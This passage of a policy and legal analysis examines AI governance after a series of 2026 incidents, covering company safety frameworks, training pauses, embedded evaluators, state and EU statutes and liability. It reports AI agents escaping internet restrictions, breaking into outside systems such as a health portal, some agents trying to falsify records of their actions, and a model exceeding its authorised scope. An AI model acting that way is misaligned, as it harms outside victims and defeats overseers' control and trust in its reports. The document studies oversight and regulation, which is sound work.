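OpenAI's framework therefore had no threshold for agents coordinating and getting around a test's barriers, as its agents did in July. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the breach. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, the main safeguards are sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse and misalignment after release.

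In *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, Goldstein objects that the industry in effect judges its own work. His solution, which he calls a long shot, is a coalition of leading companies with common tests, clear reporting requirements and uniform security practices. The coalition would reduce the disadvantage of being the only careful company, but the industry would still judge its own work.

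### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with one that dropped the unconditional pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on documents that Anthropic calls Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

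The racing model provides an argument for this change. A careful company that stops on its own may lose the lead to a less careful one. If the leader from before, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, raises its safety level from 0.4 to 0.5 on principle, the runner-up overtakes it with a safety level just under 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to about 70%.

But any company can use this argument, and Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant. If every developer's framework has such a clause and the race is close, nobody pauses, even when all of them would prefer that everyone did. An unconditional pledge might have helped break that deadlock by giving rivals one less reason to hurry. We cannot know whether Anthropic would have kept its pledge, because it removed the pledge before the incidents that might have tested it.

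### The pauses of July to September

Five months later, both companies paused some of their work anyway. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. According to its August post on alignment and security, it also paused for several weeks the riskier parts of its *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it was preparing for release. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Then an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions. By 25 September, OpenAI had stopped all training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Press Trust of India dates the incident that triggered this halt to 20 September, while NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models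 Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September.

On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

The pause in training was short. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, with internet access barred. NDTV notes that internal use of the models resumed the same day. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Shelving one release did not end the series, as AISI has since tested a GPT-6.2 Astra.

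These pauses disprove the simplest version of the race argument, in which no company ever slows down alone, but they do not show that competition has little effect. All of them followed incidents that had embarrassed the company or were about to, so the company itself bore a larger share of the harm than before. The pauses were short and partly overlapped, so neither developer had to let the other get ahead for long. OpenAI also used the September pause to make repairs it needed to train at all.

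The shelved release is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold. But GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and businesses would have had their own reasons to object to a model that went beyond its instructions. Stronger evidence would be a company delaying a model its customers want, for the sake of people who are not its customers, while a rival releases a similar one. None of the pauses clearly fits this description.

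In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged the problem of acting alone. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. This is consistent with his argument, because one company can let inspectors in by itself, while slowing down alone has the drawback described above. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators. Neither promised to slow training by any stated amount.

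### The White House Accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that each company agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

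Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and that nobody can enforce it in court. It still has advantages over a company's own framework. All six companies made the same promise on the same day, so none has to fear being the only one paying for an auditor, and the White House would see any company drop out. But the promise doesn't specify what the auditor can see and publish. OpenAI and Anthropic have since answered that question very differently, and both can say they are keeping the Accord.

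### The agencies' guide to incidents

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published it on 16 October. The title uses "super intelligence" where most people would write "AI" because an executive order had told agencies to adopt the term (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

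The guide defines a *control incident* as an event in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight their operator imposed. The limits can be explicit or implicit, and the incident doesn't have to harm outsiders. A *near-miss* is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Under these definitions, OpenAI's decision of 27 June would have been harder to defend, because agents had taken over a shared service the day before. That would count as a control incident even if staff considered it normal for a hacking test.

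Most of the practical advice matches something that went wrong over the summer. Companies should give agents only the access their task needs, discard infrastructure after one use, and limit communication between agents to intended channels. They should route any internet access through a monitored gateway and expect that agents will often find and exploit wrong settings. They should have rules for shutting agents down when something unexpected happens or a monitor fails. Before a restart, they should check that monitors, logs, internet restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A thorough check on 7 July might have caught the route that OpenAI's agents used to get back online within two days.

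The guide leaves the crucial decisions to the company. As The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes, a company should start or resume a run only when its leadership is satisfied with the risk. Those leaders also pay for any delay, so they face the same choice as the company with the $30 million safeguard. Under the guide, companies should share details with the public "as early as feasible", where appropriate. The guide doesn't set a number of days, so it would be hard to prove that Anthropic fell short by taking about 12 weeks to tell the Philadelphia police, or OpenAI by taking about as long to tell Australia.

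TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at a security company, complains that the victims of the summer's incidents were not training agents and so fall outside the guide's intended audience. This is partly unfair, since one of the guide's ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties and another includes a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But the guide does give a company like Hugging Face little advice on defending itself. The piece also points out that an agent following an attacker's hidden instructions does not count as a control incident, because somebody instructed it, though this distinction may not help the agent's owner.

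### Outside evaluators and the right to redact

Outside testers used to work mostly at a distance, on terms that could give the developer final approval over what they published. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. Reports can still disclose redactions, though. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no company redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

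An *embedded* evaluator works inside the company and can see material that the company would never send out, such as training records. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR "employee-like access". NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what was removed.

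Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level work on narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, is at this level.

OpenAI announced its own arrangements with four organisations a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

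The table compares the terms with those of an earlier pilot at OpenAI, which METR and Redwood Research ran from 21 July to 11 August.

| Evaluator | Access | What the developer can remove | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, roughly as much access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Narrowly defined material | Can challenge a redaction publicly |
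| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (July to August) | One researcher each, with access to code, documents and some technical staff | Sensitive information in a broad public summary | Could not independently disclose redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with scoped access | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can explain how redactions affect the conclusions |
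| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from December, with a handful of models and selected tests | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Can say whether restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood's pilot review found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, and the reviewers had not verified the fixes OpenAI told them it had made. The public got only a summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received.

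Companies have legitimate reasons for redactions. A detailed account of a gap in a company's monitoring is useful to attackers, and perhaps to a future model that reads it. Companies also fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to their rivals. But the same facts can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a danger. NDTV reports that both companies at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as its talks went on. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published principles for its assessors that included time to fix problems before publication. A short delay is standard practice for security flaws. It does more harm when reviewers find that a company should not have started a training run, because the run may be over by the time the report appears.

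The right to explain a redaction is a good compromise, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it an essential part of the agreement. A reader who knows that something important is missing can at least trust the conclusion less. Other restrictions are more serious. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which are the ones the public sees least. Several incidents this summer involved unreleased models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings, which gives someone above the management a chance to act on them.

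OpenAI's arrangements do not meet Altman's September pledge. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which of its staff they may interview. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the partners credible and the work valuable, and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but he also sees an apparent retreat from a much stronger promise. His reading fits the evidence better than the magazine's headline, because an evaluator with limited access can still find something the company would have preferred to keep quiet, and Transluce has promised to publish which of its requests OpenAI declined.

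Both companies also choose their own evaluators. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Yet *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in their partnership over five years. Accenture may do honest work, but it would have a lot to lose by falling out with Anthropic. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

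### What outsiders can check and companies can take back

A promise is easiest to check when breaking it would be visible. OpenAI's customers would know if it released GPT-6.1 Astra, but not if it quietly connected a training run to the internet.

| Promise | Can an outsider check it? | Can the company withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes, by publishing another |
| Hold back a model from the public | Yes | Yes |
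| Pause training | Only with inside access or the company's word | Yes |
| Bar internet access during training | Only with inside access, unless an agent gets out and somebody notices | Yes |
| Stop a run after a serious alert | Only with inside access | Yes |
| Tell the victims of an incident | The victims can, but only if they find out | Yes, except where a law requires it |
| Let evaluators publish without approval | Yes, from what the evaluators report | Only by breaking or not renewing the agreement |

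*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how to detect a loss of control without the developer's help. Drawing on interviews with 14 specialists, it identifies 12 kinds of trace that an AI system might leave, such as transcripts that users share, leaked keys in public code and unusual traffic to the cloud companies that run models. The researchers think this monitoring is worth building now, but they concede that open sources alone cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Outsiders can sometimes catch an agent at work, as Transluce's record of the crude attack on the Department of Education's site shows. But many of the most informative traces, such as a model's internal logs, belong to the companies. *Signals in the Noise* rates an AI system's spread across infrastructure as hard for an outsider to detect and much easier for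 a regulator with access to the data.

Employees can see things inside an AI company that outsiders can't. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of leading AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, signed an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism, and to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. A company that agreed would find it harder to abandon a safeguard unnoticed, though staff who own its shares have a financial reason to stay quiet.

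A company that publishes its rules can still change them, but outsiders can see the change. Reporters could describe what Anthropic removed in February because the old version of its policy was public. A training pause known only to the staff could end without anyone outside learning that it had existed. Anthropic's agreement with METR goes further than publishing a policy, because Anthropic cannot retract a finding once METR has published it.

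## Laws already in force

A company can rewrite its own framework, but not a statute. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes aimed at developers of the most capable models, though the New York and Illinois statutes do not take effect until 1 January 2027. The American statutes mostly require disclosure. Older laws on contracts, negligence, products and computer crime also apply to AI, including to the small operators that most of the new rules do not cover.

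### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 regulates models separately from the systems built on them. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations, such as multiplications). The developer must test such a model, assess and reduce its risks, and secure it against theft. The developer must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

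The Code of Practice sets out the Act's requirements in more detail, and companies can sign it voluntarily as one accepted way to show that they comply. Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must assess for every covered model. Signatories must also file a first report within a set time of learning that their model was involved in an incident: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

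Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and is one of the few bodies outside a company with the legal power to take a model off the market.

A second set of duties covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or help run a power grid. Their builders must design them so that a person can understand their output, override it, and use a stop button or something similar to halt the system in a safe state. A stop button on a trading program does not meet the safe-state requirement if it leaves the firm holding only one half of a matched pair of shares.

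This is the clearest requirement in these statutes that someone be able to stop a machine, but it does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, a system's purpose will determine whether it is high-risk. Buying flour is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the bakery's owner would have no duty under the Act to keep a working off switch.

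### California's template

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). According to its full text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the EU figure. Most of its duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

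SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. This turns the kind of promise that 16 companies made in Seoul into a legal obligation. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company secures its models, how it responds to incidents, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. But the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. A company can drop a commitment if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

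Under SB 53, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The company in the earlier example declined a $30 million safeguard because it would save only $12 million a year. The safeguard would have to prevent at least 18 provable violations a year to make up the other $18 million in avoided fines. And a company that never promised the safeguard breaks no rule by going without it. If the same company had a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. A safeguard that removed a 3% yearly chance of that fine would save an average of $18 million a year, enough to make it worth buying.

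*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also points out that the state has no systematic way to verify that companies comply with SB 53. The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It was arguing against adopting the law nationally, but the incidents of summer 2026 support its criticism, since most came to light only when companies searched their own records.

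SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish or silence a "covered employee" who tells the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and a large developer must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. Covered employees are only those responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who finds the same problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not necessarily reports of danger.

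### New York and Illinois

The other two states borrowed most of California's wording, including both size thresholds. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, will administer the law. Large developers may not build or run a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that names their owners and a contact for the office. The office can write further rules, for example on what a company must report after an incident, so New York's requirements could grow without another vote in the legislature.

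Illinois followed in July 2026, becoming the third state to put such duties on large developers and the first of the three to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Latham & Watkins report in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin on 1 January 2028. The law itself, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, Illinois General Assembly), also postpones the duty to have a framework until 1 January 2028.

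Both states raise the maximum penalty to $3 million for each violation after the first. Neither state allows private lawsuits for violations of its act, so a company attacked by an agent could not sue the developer for failing to follow its own framework, though it could still sue under the general law.

### What a company has to report

All three states require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and they define it in nearly the same words. Four kinds of event qualify:

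- somebody steals, alters or gets into a model's weights, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes about, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
- developers lose control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

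Loss of control alone is therefore not reportable. None of the acts defines the term, so a dispute over which of the three accounts of control applies would go to court, but only after somebody had been hurt. A drop in a company's share price also doesn't count as property damage. If a frontier model had caused Knight Capital's $460 million trading loss, the loss would still have been less than half of what the definition requires.

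The breach of Hugging Face probably falls outside the first three kinds of event. It might qualify as the fourth, because some agents tried to falsify the records of what they had done, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI could argue that the agents meant to fool the scorer, not the company's monitors, or that the tampering did not raise the risk of a catastrophe. The law's opening section lists loss of control as a reason for passing it, but the law at best arguably covers this breach, the largest known loss of control by a frontier developer.

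California requires a developer to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours once the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. In all three states, the limit is 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A shorter deadline helps only if the company is looking for incidents. Anthropic's earliest breach went unnoticed for about three months, and no deadline would have started during that time. New York's wording on when the deadline starts is somewhat stricter than California's, because a developer that has the facts cannot postpone the deadline by delaying its conclusion.

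The reports go to the state and stay confidential. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's regulator can choose to share them with other parts of government. The public will see only anonymous totals, from January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

### What the auditors will check

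Under the Illinois act, the auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, though it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

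These terms are better in some ways than those the companies have negotiated for themselves. A developer can't decline to be audited, and it can't pick a firm in which it has a financial interest. But the act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is uncertain whether Accenture's partnership with Anthropic would disqualify Accenture from auditing it. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

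The audit is narrower than METR's work inside Anthropic. The auditor checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosures, so a company with a weak framework can pass by following it. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. That assessment could have exposed the weaknesses in how OpenAI handled its alerts in June.

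California has chosen to regulate AI auditors before anyone has to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", and to develop procedures for removing those that lack independence or misrepresent their work. Under the bill, no company has to use one. The second, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

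A voluntary system may still have some effect through the courts. If someone sues over harm done by an AI system, SB 813 makes the fact that an audit took place relevant but not conclusive evidence. A company therefore has a reason to pay for an audit before anything goes wrong.

### Who falls outside

| Law | Start | Size threshold | Models used only inside the company | Duty to be able to stop the system | Duty to tell victims | Maximum penalty |
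|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Partly, if the company is preparing the model for release | No, but the Commission can order withdrawal | No | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | **Not yet in effect**: December 2027 and August 2028 | None; depends on use | Yes, if the company uses the system for a listed purpose | Yes | No | The same; for small firms, whichever is lower |
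| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | Framework and confidential summaries, but no public report | No | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | **Not yet in effect**: January 2027 | As in California; universities exempt for research | As in California | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | **Not yet in effect**: January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | As in California | As in California, with a yearly audit of compliance | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
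| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026; SB 813 criteria due by January 2028 | Apply to auditors, not developers | No duty | No | No | None for going without an audit |

Each of these laws requires the company to notify a government office, but none requires it to notify the person or business whose system its agent entered.

Almost none of the rules in the table apply to individuals and small firms, such as Summer Yue and PocketOS. The AI Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A student who downloads an open-weight model and trains it a little further would not become a frontier developer in California or New York, because the definition there depends on how much computing power the student used. Only the EU's rules on high-risk systems apply regardless of size, and they cover a short list of uses.

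All three states require frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but the main penalties apply only to large developers. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53's opening section that models from smaller companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that the state may need another law. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. Open-weight models follow so closely behind the best closed ones that a yearly review could be late.

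The three states' laws cover unreleased models, but they require a public report only when a company makes a model available to others, which it may never do with a research model. For internal use, a large developer must send private summaries of its own risk assessments to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the developer choose that schedule, while New York's office must agree to it. The summaries concern catastrophes, so a company could file them all without mentioning that its agents had been reading strangers' files.

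### Liability without an AI statute

Older law can already deal with the four days when the bakery's agent overspent on flour. According to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Dickinson Wright, nearly every American state has adopted a uniform act under which a contract made by an "electronic agent" can bind its owner, even if no human reviewed it. The mill can therefore probably hold the bakery to the order and claim its losses on the half that the owner cancelled. The owner can't defend himself by saying that he never chose to buy so much. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's similar defence that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer.

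The owner may then want the developer to pay. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest agent developers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause binds only the companies that agreed to it. Suppose the bakery's agent had wiped the mill's order book, at a cost of $200,000. The mill signed nothing with the developer, so it could sue both the bakery and the developer. If it collected from the bakery alone, the clause would make it hard for the bakery to recover the money from the developer.

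Putting the cost on the customer can be justified, because the customer decides what the agent is for and whether it holds a payment card. But the customer cannot retrain the model or see how often it has failed elsewhere. If the fault lies in the model, the clause makes the party least able to prevent the loss pay for it, and gives the developer less reason to pay for safeguards.

Someone who has no contract with the defendant would usually sue for *negligence*, and would have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law recognises. What reasonable care requires with agents is still an open question. A court can look at what competent operators do, so voluntary guidance such as NIST's list of practices could gain some legal force. Everett Lupton, an attorney interviewed in Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with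 something a human hands it*, suggests similar practices. He says that since nobody can follow every action an agent takes, companies can limit its access, keep detailed logs, require approval for sensitive steps and stop it automatically when something unusual happens.

A negligence suit also lets the claimant demand the defendant's internal documents, which is not possible under any of the state AI laws. Its main weakness is that American courts often refuse to compensate financial losses when nobody was injured and no property was damaged. The rival baker who could find no flour that week has almost no chance of winning, because buying up flour is lawful and the agent did nothing to him.

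*Product liability* depends on whether the product was defective, and the claimant may not need to prove that anyone was careless. It was long doubtful whether software counts as a product. Dickinson Wright cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida let such claims against a chatbot company proceed in 2025, without deciding who was right. The theory suits an agent that a company has sold, but it fits one still in training much less well because nobody has bought it.

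### Computer crime when nobody chose to break in

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Robert Morris meant his worm to enter other people's machines, but when an AI agent breaks into a computer, there may be no person who intended it. The staff who start a test intend the agent to finish a task, and the agent's own steps lead to the break-in.

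One way around this would be to treat the agent like an employee. A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on its behalf, because the law attributes the employee's intention to the company. But Dickinson Wright explains that the leading American summary of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of its user, not as a legal agent. That rule helps the mill, since an owner is responsible for what his instrument orders, but it hinders a prosecutor because an instrument has no intention for the law to attribute.

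The gap narrows once a company knows what its agents do. Managers who learned that an agent was inside a stranger's network and let it continue would struggle to deny that they intended the access from then on. Courts may also treat people who deliberately avoid learning an obvious fact as if they knew it. Neither point applies to a company that honestly failed to notice, which is how the developers describe most of the summer's cases. A company that carefully monitors its agents but fails to act on what it sees may even face more criminal risk than one that doesn't look.

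Under the same statute, a victim with at least $5,000 in losses can sue for money but must prove the same intention. A negligence claim does not require that proof because it depends on what the company should have known.

### The Medicare breach, rule by rule

In June 2026, OpenAI's agent got around blocks on an Australian health statistics portal. Eighty-three days later, the company emailed the agency that runs the portal. According to Live Science, the agent also reached three other government systems, and the portal held aggregate figures, with individual claims kept in separate systems. How would each rule treat the case?

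OpenAI had nothing to report to California under SB 53. The law covers models that OpenAI, as a large frontier developer, uses internally. But even if the agent's model was above the computing threshold, what happened met none of the law's four definitions of a critical safety incident. Nobody stole the model's weights, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. OpenAI arguably lost control of the agent, but nobody was hurt. The agent evaded the portal's defences, not OpenAI's monitoring.

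OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, so if it had qualified, the 15 days for reporting it would have run out by 27 August, two weeks before the email. The report would have gone to California's emergency office, which would have had no duty to pass it to Canberra.

The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in effect, and their definitions would have excluded the breach for the same reasons. New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline, so a report on an incident recorded on 12 August would have been due on 15 August. The EU's AI Act concerns risks to the European market, so an Australian portal is outside its purpose, and a purely internal model may be outside its scope.

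**Data breach law.** Australia's privacy law did not oblige OpenAI to tell anyone either. It requires an organisation to tell people when it has lost control of their personal information, and that duty falls on the organisation that held the data, not on the intruder. OpenAI also found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records.

**Computer crime.** Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, if the person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. No one at OpenAI is known to have had either state of mind. A prosecutor may be able to rely on the Code's rule that a court can attribute intention to a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. OpenAI had rewarded agents in training for getting around obstacles, but calling that a corporate culture would be a stretch, since the provision was written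 with managers and staff in mind. It is also unclear whether an AI agent's act counts as the company's act.

**Contract and product liability.** OpenAI had not sold the Australian government anything in this case, so there was no contract to break unless the portal had terms of use that bound OpenAI. The agent was an internal research agent, not a product that anyone had bought.

**Negligence** is the best fit. The agency would have to prove that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger. There is some evidence of this, because a team at OpenAI had noticed other agents getting forbidden internet access more than three weeks earlier. The agency would also have to show a loss. Investigating and securing the systems cost money, but a court might class that as a purely financial loss. The delay in telling the agency would add to the claim only if it made the damage worse.

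The long silence that angered Australian ministers most probably broke none of these rules. The agency has a fairly strong civil claim over the breach itself, though the sum may be modest. A criminal case would need a court to extend the law.

### Enforcement so far

The known legal actions mostly rely on older law. Dickinson Wright describes two lawsuits against OpenAI. In the first, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology is suing under California's computer access and unfair competition laws. In its answer, OpenAI points to the technical report it published, the slowdown in its development and the model it held back. Those facts may persuade a judge that the company has since become more careful, but they don't bear on whether its agents broke in. The non-profit's unfair competition claim also faces a difficulty, because a private party can sue under that law only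 if it lost money or property.

Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, brought the second and more ambitious suit, against OpenAI and Sam Altman personally. He claims that the company misled consumers about how safe its product is. He wants a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by a third party, and from advertising ChatGPT as safe, accurate or reliable. If a court granted the first restriction, it would be using an old consumer law to impose something close to a licensing requirement for training, which no American state has written into its AI statutes. Courts usually fit an injunction to the harm a claimant has proved, so an order that broad seems unlikely.

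The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States. Reuters reported on 30 September that an official had confirmed an FTC investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, and Axios reported that it had been under way for weeks. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing. The FTC's rules against deception would apply most directly to a company that told customers its agents stay within their instructions while its own records showed that they did not.

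The European Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself, and fine a company that withholds information or access, though its power to fine dates only from August 2026. None of the three states gave its regulator investigative powers this strong.

Australia's parliament has opened an inquiry, which Live Science describes as intensifying. Such an inquiry can question witnesses and recommend laws, but it cannot fine OpenAI or award compensation.

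### What binds across borders

The Medicare breach involved an American company and an Australian victim, and no treaty required either government to warn the other. The main treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. It binds states that ratify it, not companies. A state must apply it to public bodies and to private firms acting for them. For other private firms, the state may either apply the treaty's obligations or address the risks in some other way. The treaty also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights or democracy, so it may or may not cover an unreleased agent that gets outside its training environment.

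The United States and China announced on 25 September that they had agreed to a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, Axios reported. Neither requires anything of developers. A government can use such a channel only if it knows what its own companies' agents have done, and SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell anyone about the Medicare portal.

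## Proposed rules, tested against known failures

No American AI statute requires a developer to be able to stop its own model. After the Hugging Face breach, members of Congress proposed requiring this. They also proposed making companies liable for what their agents do, having licensed inspectors assess the largest developers, and banning the most capable systems. None of these proposals had become law by the beginning of December 2026.

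| Proposal | Approach | Lead sponsors | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
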